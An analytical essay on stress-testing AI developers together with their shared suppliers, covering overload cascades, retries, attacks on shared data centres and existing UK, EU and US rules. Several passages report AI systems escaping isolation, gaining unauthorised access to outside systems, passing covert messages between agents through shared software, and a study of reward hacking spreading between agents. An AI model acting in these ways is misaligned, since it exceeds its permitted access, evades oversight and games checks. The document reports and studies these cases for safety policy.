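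But an overloaded service may also slow down or crash. Suppose C's output halves to 70 requests a minute when its load exceeds 154, which is 110% of capacity. C then turns away 95 of the 165 requests it receives, and total unmet demand rises to 30 + 95 = 125. The second round adds 50 to the first-round harm of 75. If C treats all requests alike, about 69 of its own customers' 120 requests go unanswered, even though its supplier is working normally.

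If a share m of the refused requests moves, C's load is 120 + 75m. It reaches the limit when

m = (154 − 120) ÷ 75, or about 45%.

| Share that moves to C | Load on C | Unmet demand if C refuses the excess cleanly | Unmet demand if overload halves C's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 75 | 75 |
| 20% | 135 | 60 | 60 |
| 40% | 150 | 55 | 55 |
| 50% | 157.5 | 55 | 125 |
| 60% | 165 | 55 | 125 |

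A designer who tried only the 40% case would conclude that spillover helps. The ECB's bank model repeats its cycle until further losses are close to zero, but one pass is enough here because C's refused requests could only go to A and B, which are already full.

### How retries change the result

Automatic retries of failed requests can overload C even when fewer users move. When 40% of the refused requests move, C's load is 150, of which it serves 140 and refuses 10. But if retries multiply the moved traffic by 1.5, those 30 requests become 45. C's load is again 165, its output halves, and unmet demand is at least 125. The designer should count retries in C's load but not in unmet demand, because the user still wants only one answer.

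Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, give a formula for this multiplier. If each attempt fails with probability p and the software retries up to n times, the expected traffic is multiplied by

1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ.

At a 50% failure rate, the multiplier is 1.5 with one retry and 1.875 with three. When Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services, retries multiplied the peak load by only 1.18 to 1.34, mainly because full queues dropped the excess. Even 1.18 would push C over its limit in the 40% case, where it can take a multiplier of at most 34 ÷ 30, or about 1.13.

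C's own refusals could be enough to cause this. If it refuses 10 requests in one minute and all the senders retry in the next, its load rises from 150 to 160.

Retries multiply faster when several layers of software each make them. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, gives an example with three layers that each try a request up to four times. One user action can then produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on an overloaded database. An AI request could also pass through several layers, such as an app, a routing service and a developer's own software library, each with its own retry settings.

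The timing of retries also matters. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 simultaneous requests switching to a backup AI provider that accepts 15 a minute. If the software always waits two seconds before retrying, the refused requests return together and exceed the limit again. Random delays spread them out. The limit of 15 is typical of a free account, so a large paying customer would have a higher limit, but its software could still retry many requests at the same time. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry configurations in 23 open-source projects, and only one randomised its delay.

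### Does overload really reduce output?

Whether the second round helps or hurts depends on the assumption that C's output halves. Google's guide describes a similar case: a group of servers handling 1,000 requests a second receives 1,200 after a neighbouring group fails. The servers run short of resources and start to crash or miss deadlines, and successful requests fall well below 1,000 a second. Google draws on long experience, but these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

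Sida He (2026), in *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets*, measured a larger fall in completed work with a language model that answered requests from simulated robots. Each robot had a long and growing conversation with the model. Increasing the number of robots by 60%, from 20 to 32, cut the requests completed per second by 75%, from about 2.4 to 0.6. The server normally keeps its earlier calculations for each conversation in memory. When there were too many conversations, it discarded some of those calculations and processed the text again, which left less time for new answers.

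The fall was sometimes delayed. With 24 robots, four of six runs began to lose efficiency after 8 to 20 minutes, and the other two showed no loss during the full half-hour. A system could therefore have passed a five-minute load test and begun to lose efficiency minutes later.

*Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) uses a mathematical model to derive a figure closer to the example's. In the model, a server that accepts too many requests runs out of memory as the answers grow, then must drop some requests and restart them. Output can fall by nearly 50% if the requests are alike and the answers are long compared with the prompts. Some mixtures of request lengths avoid the problem.

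Halving is therefore a plausible assumption for a badly protected AI service, but not a general rule. The sudden drop at 110% has much less support, and a real service might decline gradually or fail at a different load. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), a paper by Amazon researchers, reports that good defences prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. It studies the rare failures that continue after the original fault has gone.

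### When C stays overloaded after X returns

Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A temporary problem cuts its capacity to 600, so some requests fail and retries raise the load to 1,400. The service is still overloaded when its capacity returns to 1,000. The paper attributes four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade to such failures.

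The AWS outage of October 2025 included another second-round effect. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers had corrected the original addressing fault by 2:25 a.m. But the system that manages AWS's physical servers then had so much delayed work that tasks kept expiring before it could finish them and had to be queued again. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, which recovered about three hours after the original repair.

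In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) produced the same effect in an AI system. They sent a language model requests at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, and then returned it to 60%. Without retries, service recovered in eight to nine minutes. With up to three retries per request, the system delivered no responses to requests that arrived during the next 12 minutes. Each request could be tried up to four times, so the load could reach 4 × 60%, or 240% of capacity.

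Their test was harsher than some normal settings. The software gave up on each attempt after two minutes and made one more retry than OpenAI's standard Python library does by default. In Sida He's experiments, by contrast, the system recovered once the extra load ended. Recovery therefore depends on the setup, and a stress test needs to check whether it happens.

In the invented example, suppose engineers repair X after an hour and everyone returns to A and B. If C is still answering only 70 requests a minute, its own 120 are enough to keep it overloaded. C would then leave 50 requests a minute unanswered, although it never rented anything from X.

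### Two ways to prevent the collapse

C could buy more capacity. With at least 150, it could take a load of 165 without exceeding 110%. At exactly 150, total unmet demand would be 45 instead of 125, so 10 units of extra capacity would prevent 80 units of harm. However, the capacity C needs depends on what other people's users and software do:

minimum capacity = (120 + 75mr) ÷ 1.1,

where r is the retry multiplier. If 60% of the refused requests move and retries multiply them by 1.5, C needs about 171.

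The other remedy is for C to accept no more than 140 requests a minute and refuse the rest before starting work on them. Unmet demand would then be 55 in the original case and would stay at 55 however many more requests arrived, provided refusing them used almost no computing. Google's *Handling Overload* describes traffic controls that apply the same idea to a whole data centre, sending it no more requests than its servers can process.

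Sida He tested a limit of this kind. With 32 robots waiting for service, allowing only 16 to be active at a time raised output from 0.6 to about 2.2 requests a second, and whole tasks completed from 1.3 to between 5.0 and 5.6 a minute. A version that adjusted its own limit did worse, at about 1.3 requests a second, because it relied on a memory reading that did not show the problem. A developer should test its limit under overload before relying on it.

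Zhang and Wang also restored service by capping retries, but many requests from the overload period never received an answer. When they instead connected each retry to the work already under way for the same request, the system delivered every request, though some arrived late. This method failed if the system cancelled the first attempt before the retry arrived.

### What the example leaves out

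The example assumes that A and B refuse excess requests cleanly, without losing output. After X fails, A's demand is 167% of its remaining capacity and B's is 178%. If their output also halved under overload, they would turn away 127.5 requests a minute in the first round instead of 75. A careful test of each developer alone could find these extra refusals.

Suppose A uses another 40 units of capacity outside X for research training jobs. If it can pause these jobs and serve customers instead, it turns nobody away. B still refuses 35 requests, 21 of them move to C, and total unmet demand falls to 15. Pausing the jobs would therefore protect C as well.

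Suppose Y has 20 units of idle chips, and both B and C plan to rent them. Total unmet demand is 35 whichever developer gets them, but C is closer to its limit if B does. C's load is then 153, 1 below its limit of 154. If C gets the chips, its load is 165, but its limit rises to 176, which leaves a margin of 11. Y would have no reason to consider C's margin when choosing a customer.

C could charge newcomers more. If that meant 40% moved instead of 60%, C would avoid the collapse, at least if there were no retries. But a person on a fixed monthly subscription would not notice a higher price per request.

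If C serves its own customers first, it can answer all 120 of their requests and 20 from newcomers. Total unmet demand is still 55, but all of it now comes from users of A and B, so the developers would need to agree in advance how to identify the critical users among them.

A request moved to C may take more work than an ordinary one because C has no saved calculations from earlier in the conversation. In Sida He's measurements, a reply in a very long conversation took an estimated 6.8 seconds without those calculations and 1.7 seconds with them. A test that counts only requests could therefore badly underestimate the load from users who arrive in the middle of long tasks.

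### What to measure

To replace the invented numbers, a designer would need data from all three developers and their larger customers.

| Quantity | Value in the example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refused requests that moves to C | 60% | Compare C's traffic before and during outages at A and B; ask business customers which backup they have set up |
| Retry multiplier | 1 or 1.5 | Give each request an identifier that stays the same when software sends it again |
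| Load at which C's output falls | 110% of capacity | Raise the load past the breaking point in a controlled test |
| Output after the fall | 50% | Continue the test long enough to catch a delayed collapse |
| Load at which C recovers | Not set | Lower the load gradually and record when output returns |

Google recommends loading a service until it breaks, with both sudden and gradual increases, and then checking whether it recovers without human help. A developer could begin on a small, separate group of servers. But test traffic may differ from real traffic, so Google also recommends careful tests on a small part of the live service, with spare capacity ready in case the protections fail.

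The share of refused requests that moves to C will be the hardest quantity to estimate, because it can change with every outage. A business that has already connected its software to C can switch in seconds, while one that has to negotiate a contract cannot switch the same day. The designer should therefore test a range of shares and report the share above which C fails. A finding that C fails if more than 45% of the refused requests move is more useful than a forecast that is right only if 60% move.

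### When somebody chooses to attack X

The example assumes that X fails. The number of developers that rent from X does not necessarily affect the chance of an accident such as a fire, but an attacker may choose X because so many developers depend on it.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this choice. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the Federal Reserve System, though the paper is preliminary and represents only their views. It mainly covers financial firms whose AI agents share a model or another service, but the reasoning could also apply to AI developers that share a data centre.

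An attacker in the model can strike a shared provider with K dependents or a single target elsewhere. An attack on the provider does harm M to each dependent, while an attack on the single target does harm v. The attacker values each unit of harm at λ. Attacking the provider costs c₁ plus an expected penalty P for being identified and punished, and attacking the single target costs c₂. The shared provider becomes the better target when

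K > (c₁ + P − c₂ + λv) ÷ (λM).

In the paper's numerical example, an attacker seeking profit switches to the shared provider once it has about 36 dependents, and one seeking disruption does so at about five. The parameters are illustrative, so neither number is an estimate for real suppliers. Better security and a higher chance of punishment both raise the threshold.

Nagaraj and Lee also model an attacker who chooses how much effort to spend. The probability of an attack then rises in proportion to K until it reaches 100%. Up to that point, doubling the number of dependents doubles both the probability of an attack and the total harm it would do, so the expected harm quadruples.

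These results depend on the assumption that the attacker's reward grows with K but the cost of the attack does not. A provider with more customers may be able to afford better security. If each new dependent raised the cost of an attack by at least λM, adding dependents would never make the provider the better target.

The model also fixes the harm per dependent, but second-round effects could change it. In the invented example, an attack on X leaves 125 requests a minute unmet if C collapses, but only 55 if C limits what it accepts. C's limit would therefore make X a less attractive target for an attacker seeking disruption, even though C is not X's customer.

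Past incidents may not reveal this danger. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most attackers prefer smaller and easier targets, so past incidents reveal little about the few who would attack a shared provider. A designer should therefore include the loss of X in the test even if nobody has attacked X before.

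## What the test would add to evaluations of single developers

In the invented example, C passed its own test because it did not rent from X, yet it could still collapse when X's customers lost service. Current evaluations of AI developers would rarely examine X. Most are single-firm evaluations, which assess one developer's models, safeguards or risk management in isolation, and they focus on what a model could or would do.

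### What evaluators examine in late 2026

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help cause serious harm. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this met the "Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, so Astra needed stronger safeguards. Safeguard tests check whether such protections work, for instance by attacking them.

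A UK government test of Claude Mythos 5 revealed behaviour that no test of suppliers would have revealed. The UK AI Security Institute gave the model a hacking exercise 43 times, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

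Developers compile this kind of evidence in risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate sections on misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and on AI that automates AI research. The misalignment section rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February but raised it to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

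Outside reviewers check the argument. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

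METR had better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk, this time from automated research, was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. The organiser of a supplier test would face the same problem, because rivals would also want the useful details about contracts and spare chips.

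Reviewers' access is improving. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic now gives six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a similar pilot with METR and three other research groups. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

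Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger that AI agents used inside a developer might escape the developer's control. Because the danger in each case came from a company's own agents, the pilot was closer to four single-firm evaluations than to a system-wide test.

### Safety cases and the 35-second halt

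A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that something is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases, but the method is not yet finished for AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls them "an aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines.

OpenAI followed this in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it handles a model during research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It tightened these controls after a research model got out of its isolated environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

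A central system can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explains that the stop works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. The output also stops if the central system fails.

In an incident on 20 September, most of the delay in halting a job came after a person had begun to investigate. A research agent had exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A fast switch shortens only the last step of halting a job, because somebody still has to decide to use it.

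That pause in training delayed research but did not take a service away from customers. If OpenAI had to withdraw a public model, many of its users would turn to rivals. A designer could use OpenAI's 35 seconds as the start of such a scenario, but would need to know how much spare capacity the rivals had to work out what would happen next.

### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", but it doesn't use the term in its financial sense, which would cover contagion between firms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes Kaufman and Scott's widely cited financial definition, which refers to breakdowns "in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components".

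The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the wide effects of a powerful model. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale "across the value chain". The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A fire at a shared data centre does not fit this definition well. The Act describes harm that spreads downstream, from a model to the products that other companies build on it, whereas the fire starts upstream of the model. The harm is also not specific to advanced capabilities, because a fire stops an old chatbot as easily as a new one.

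Hacker and colleagues criticise the definition for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, whereas research on finance has long focused on interactions. They propose four levels of systemic risk, one of which covers several models failing together, for example because developers trained them on similar data. That level is much closer to a joint failure through a shared supplier, although it describes a weakness that the models have in common.

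The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks to public safety and society, so a developer could choose to add the loss of a supplier. Hacker and colleagues expect attention to stay on the four specified risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the Code, covers the same four.

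Two duties in the Act itself relate more closely to suppliers. Developers must protect these models and their physical infrastructure, which should include rented data centres, against cyberattack. They must also report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the first duty does not cover fires, missed payments or competition for chips, and a report made after an incident comes too late to warn that two developers rely on the same backup.

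The American state laws also regulate developers one at a time. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping to make a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition does not cover a model suddenly becoming unavailable, and SB 53 does not require developers to test for the failure of a supplier.

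New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York duties include publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Neither summary mentions a duty to test for supplier failure or joint failure, though a summary can omit a relevant clause.

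### Seven risks, three kinds of test

Someone could accept that these evaluations leave out suppliers and still doubt that a system-wide test is the right fix. A simpler fix would be to include the loss of a supplier in each developer's test.

| Risk | Single-firm evaluation | Single-firm test that includes supplier failure | What a system-wide test would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss of service | Would not reveal it | Reveals the developer's own lost capacity | Competing claims on idle chips; users who overload a rival |
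| Compromised common supplier | Might find the fault | Reveals whether the developer can stop, inspect and rebuild | Which developers would have to stop together |
| Funding contagion | Would not reveal it | Reveals how long the developer's cash would last | Effects on suppliers, lenders and rivals |
| Safety work squeezed by scarce compute | Reveals it only if reviewers see how the developer divides its chips | Reveals what the developer would cut | How large the shortage would be, and how much traffic would arrive |
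| Dangerous model capability | Main way to find it | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Misaligned behaviour | Finds some of it | Nothing more | Nothing more about the model itself |
| Misuse | Tests one developer's safeguards | Reveals whether they survive the loss of chips | Whether they survive a rush of users from rivals |

Only joint loss of service and funding contagion depend mainly on how firms affect one another. A good single-firm test would find much of the problem when a supplier is compromised or safety work is squeezed.

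**Joint loss of service.** Supervisors could test every developer separately against the same data-centre failure and add up the lost capacity to get the first-round effect right. They could also tell each developer to assume that it would find no replacement chips and that its traffic would rise by 40%. This cheaper test would catch many weak plans.

Its drawback is that supervisors would have to guess both numbers. If they guessed too high, every developer might pay for reserves the group did not need. If they guessed too low, a developer could pass and then fail for the same reason as C in the example, where whether the second round helped or hurt depended on the share of users who moved. A system-wide test replaces at least some of the guesses with developers' and suppliers' actual plans.

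**A compromised common supplier.** A developer working alone can find a supplier's fault, though not always quickly. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same evaluation partner had built all four evaluations and that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth because its search overlooked some transcripts with internet access. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

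That search could only cover Anthropic's own records. If the partner had built evaluations for another developer, those evaluations could have contained the same mistake. The quickest way to find out would be to ask the partner who its customers are or to ask every developer about the partner. An incident-sharing scheme could do this without a stress test. The test would add an estimate of what would happen if several developers had to stop using the partner in the same week.

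Often only one firm knows about such faults. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that nobody in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of it. Firms keep what they know confidential, and some risks appear only when several firms' technologies interact. They are mostly concerned with businesses that use AI, but a developer that rents from a cloud company without knowing who that company's landlords are is in much the same position.

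**Funding contagion.** A rival's missed payment could stop work on a developer's new data centre, and none of the capability or alignment tests above would reveal this. A test of the developer's own finances would show how many months it could survive without new money. To learn whether a rival's missed payment would affect the developer, testers would need to include the suppliers and their lenders.

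A compute shortage could lead a developer to cut safety work. METR's staff inside Anthropic might notice if the company moved chips from safety research to paying customers, but only afterwards. In a single-firm test, testers could ask the company in advance what it would cut if it lost a third of its chips. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier models' output in research and internal use, and uses AI agents alongside people to investigate misuse after release. These checks also need compute, so a shortage could weaken them just as demand rose.

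Supplier tests would add little to evaluations of capability or misalignment, because losing a data centre doesn't change what information a model can give about viruses or whether it follows instructions. Misuse is slightly different because it can involve several developers. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI combines evidence from several accounts when it looks for attackers. An attacker who did half the work on ChatGPT and half on Claude might still look harmless to both companies. Developers could catch this attacker by sharing evidence, but a map of their suppliers would not help.

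### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents often work in teams and read one another's code, so a fault can also spread between them even if every supplier is working normally. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it.

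Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The rules forbade code that simply returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the automated check had accepted it.

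Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of the increase from 7% to 94% came from the instructions, because 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that passing code would be accepted. A fairer measure comes from an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, an older model.

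Rejecting cheats only partly deterred later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%.

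Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying explained only part of this, since 14% of agents in another experiment cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

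The agents also reacted in ways that reduced the harm. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Warnings worked much less well once the check had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The experiments show that testing an agent alone can badly understate how much it cheats in a group. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in real work, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The networks also ran on a single OpenAI model, so they don't show how cheating would spread in a group of different models. A model as resistant as Claude Opus 5.5 might slow it down.

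A supplier map would miss this channel, because the cheating passed through a shared record rather than a failed data centre or an unpaid bill. Even a map that included shared software could mislead. In OpenAI's July incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages in Artifactory, a service OpenAI used to manage software components. A mapmaker might have listed Artifactory as something that could break, without realising that agents could use it to communicate.

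A single developer can look for this without a joint stress test. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations, and a developer can do that with its own models. Developers would need to cooperate only to test mixed groups, such as Claude and ChatGPT agents working in the same customer's code.

### Would a supplier test distract from graver risks?

A critic could accept the whole comparison and still oppose the test, because it does least to reveal dangerous capability and misalignment, the risks that could do the most irreversible harm. A developer can rebuild a data centre after a fire, but it may be impossible to undo the release of an engineered virus or recover control of a model that has copied itself elsewhere. The most alarming incidents of 2026 also started inside tests and research systems, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which more spare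 chips would not have prevented.

Skilled people are scarce as well. METR was reviewing Anthropic while preparing to work inside OpenAI, and it found in its October review that Anthropic's evidence was still far from adequate. Developers already have a reason to prevent outages, though, because outages drive away customers and reduce revenue. A new test might even make a developer slower to stop a dangerous model, unless the scoring exempted deliberate halts.

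The critic is right that if a supplier test would delay a review of a model's capabilities or alignment, the review should come first. But the two jobs mostly need different people. Cloud engineers can measure spare capacity and credit analysts can trace loans while METR's researchers continue examining models. The exception is the developers' security and monitoring staff, who would have to answer questions for both. Starting with a desktop exercise would limit that burden, and organisers could postpone the exercise for any developer dealing with a serious incident.

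A developer loses money when its own customers leave, so it has good reason to protect them from outages. It has much less reason to pay for spare capacity that would protect a rival's customers, and it cannot see the rival's plans. Competition therefore leaves some of the risk they share unaddressed, even if every company manages its own outages well.

AI safety researchers also have a reason to want the test, because the halted-model scenario could make a real halt easier to order. If an evaluator finds that a widely used model is deceiving its operators, people who want to keep it running can argue that stopping it would do more harm. The developer could check that argument against the test results, which would show which rival could serve the critical users and how much traffic that rival could accept before its monitoring fell behind.

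## Deciding who runs the test and what follows from it

No authority has the job of testing AI developers together with their suppliers. Several people and institutions have proposed stress tests for AI, but most would cover the banks and investors that use it.

### Whom the existing proposals would test

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs that scrutinises the finance ministry, called for AI-specific stress tests to show how ready financial firms were for a market shock involving AI. The Committee also wanted the government to bring major AI and cloud providers under the financial regulators' oversight by the end of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the Committee's report as background to the government's first decisions under that regime.

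The Bank of England told MPs that it was simulating how AI trading agents might behave, according to QA Financial, a trade publication. The Bank is worried about herding, where many agents interpret the market in the same way and may all sell at once.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate how much damage this could do. Investors in their model who use AI share some of their errors, and their systems retrain on prices that their own earlier predictions have moved. The worst market losses are then multiplied by

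1 ÷ (1 − r),

where r rises with the share of investors using AI, the similarity of their signals and the strength of the feedback from predictions to prices. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes the losses 18% to 54% larger. The range is uncertain because they inferred the feedback indirectly, from how long prices stayed away from their underlying value. The institutions in the model are all investors, and a data-centre failure plays no part in it.

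The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) comes closer to covering AI developers. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026), it warns that models good at finding software flaws could cut the time available to fix those flaws from weeks to hours. It calls for joint work by AI providers, software companies, banks and authorities, and says authorities need to get better at stress testing, among other things. But the report is about harm to finance, and it treats AI developers as suppliers.

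The ESRB also describes a small real example of the halted-model scenario. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had let selected organisations use a powerful model to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic then suspended access to the affected models for every customer, citing US export controls. A second cloud provider would not have helped those customers, because the obstacle was legal.

One proposal that does cover developers is the "Scenario Response Registry", which Mengesha (2026) suggests in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel would write the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating the event that triggers action, the action itself and the resources set aside for it. The authority would then check the plans for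 gaps and overlaps.

Filing plans in this way is much like the first round of the Bank of England's system-wide exercise, and an authority that compared the filings could notice that two developers were counting on the same idle chips. But the proposal has no second round in which firms revise their plans after learning that the chips are taken, and it includes no calculation of the total harm. Mengesha's examples are mostly dangers from the models, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control, but a supplier failure would fit the same form.

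Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Firms might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met. The bond would discourage empty promises but could also push a firm to follow a plan that had turned out to be wrong.

### What the UK can demand of suppliers

British financial regulators already have legal powers over some of the suppliers on the map. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee those services together.

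The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover European or British companies in the Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle groups, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine, so by early December the government had met the Committee's request for cloud providers but not for independent AI developers. It could still add them, since Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) describes designation as a rolling process.

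A designated company must assess its own resilience within three months of designation and then every year. The Bank of England (2024) and the other two regulators, in their joint statement of expectations, also require scenario tests within 12 months of designation and at least annually after that. For the first four companies, the self-assessment was due by mid-October 2026 and the tests by mid-July 2027. Each test must assume that the disruption has already happened. The scenarios must regularly include the failure of an important supplier further up the chain and the loss of energy or communications.

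The regulators can add their own scenarios, review several companies on the same subject, appoint outside experts to report on a company, and order it to start or stop doing something. The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains that they can also request information from other companies in the same group, which matters because the designated Microsoft company is Irish and its parent is American.

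The regulators could therefore give Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle the same scenario, such as the loss of a large cloud region, and ask each how many spare chips it would have and which customers would get them. Neither developers nor outsiders have access to this information.

However, the regime covers only services that matter to British finance. The regulators could probably ask about chips that run a bank's fraud-detection model, but would find it harder to justify asking about a research cluster in Tennessee. SpaceX and CoreWeave are not on the list. Although Google and Microsoft develop AI models, designation does not put their research labs under the regulators' supervision. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation.

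If the Treasury designated Anthropic, the company would have to map its main suppliers, test the loss of one and plan for an orderly end to its service, including after insolvency. These requirements would cover much of the single-firm test with supplier failure described earlier, but they would not show what OpenAI planned to do at the same time.

### The EU's version, and the supplier registers

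Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage and test their technology risks, and has let the EU's financial authorities examine the governance, risk management and resilience of critical technology suppliers. By mid-2026 they had designated 19 such suppliers, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* names eight, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, but no independent AI developers.

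Some practitioners doubt how far DORA extends. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Britain has a similar problem because its rules apply wherever a company provides the service from, but regulators can enforce them only against companies the Treasury has named. They would have a much better chance of getting information about a data centre in Memphis than of ordering changes there.

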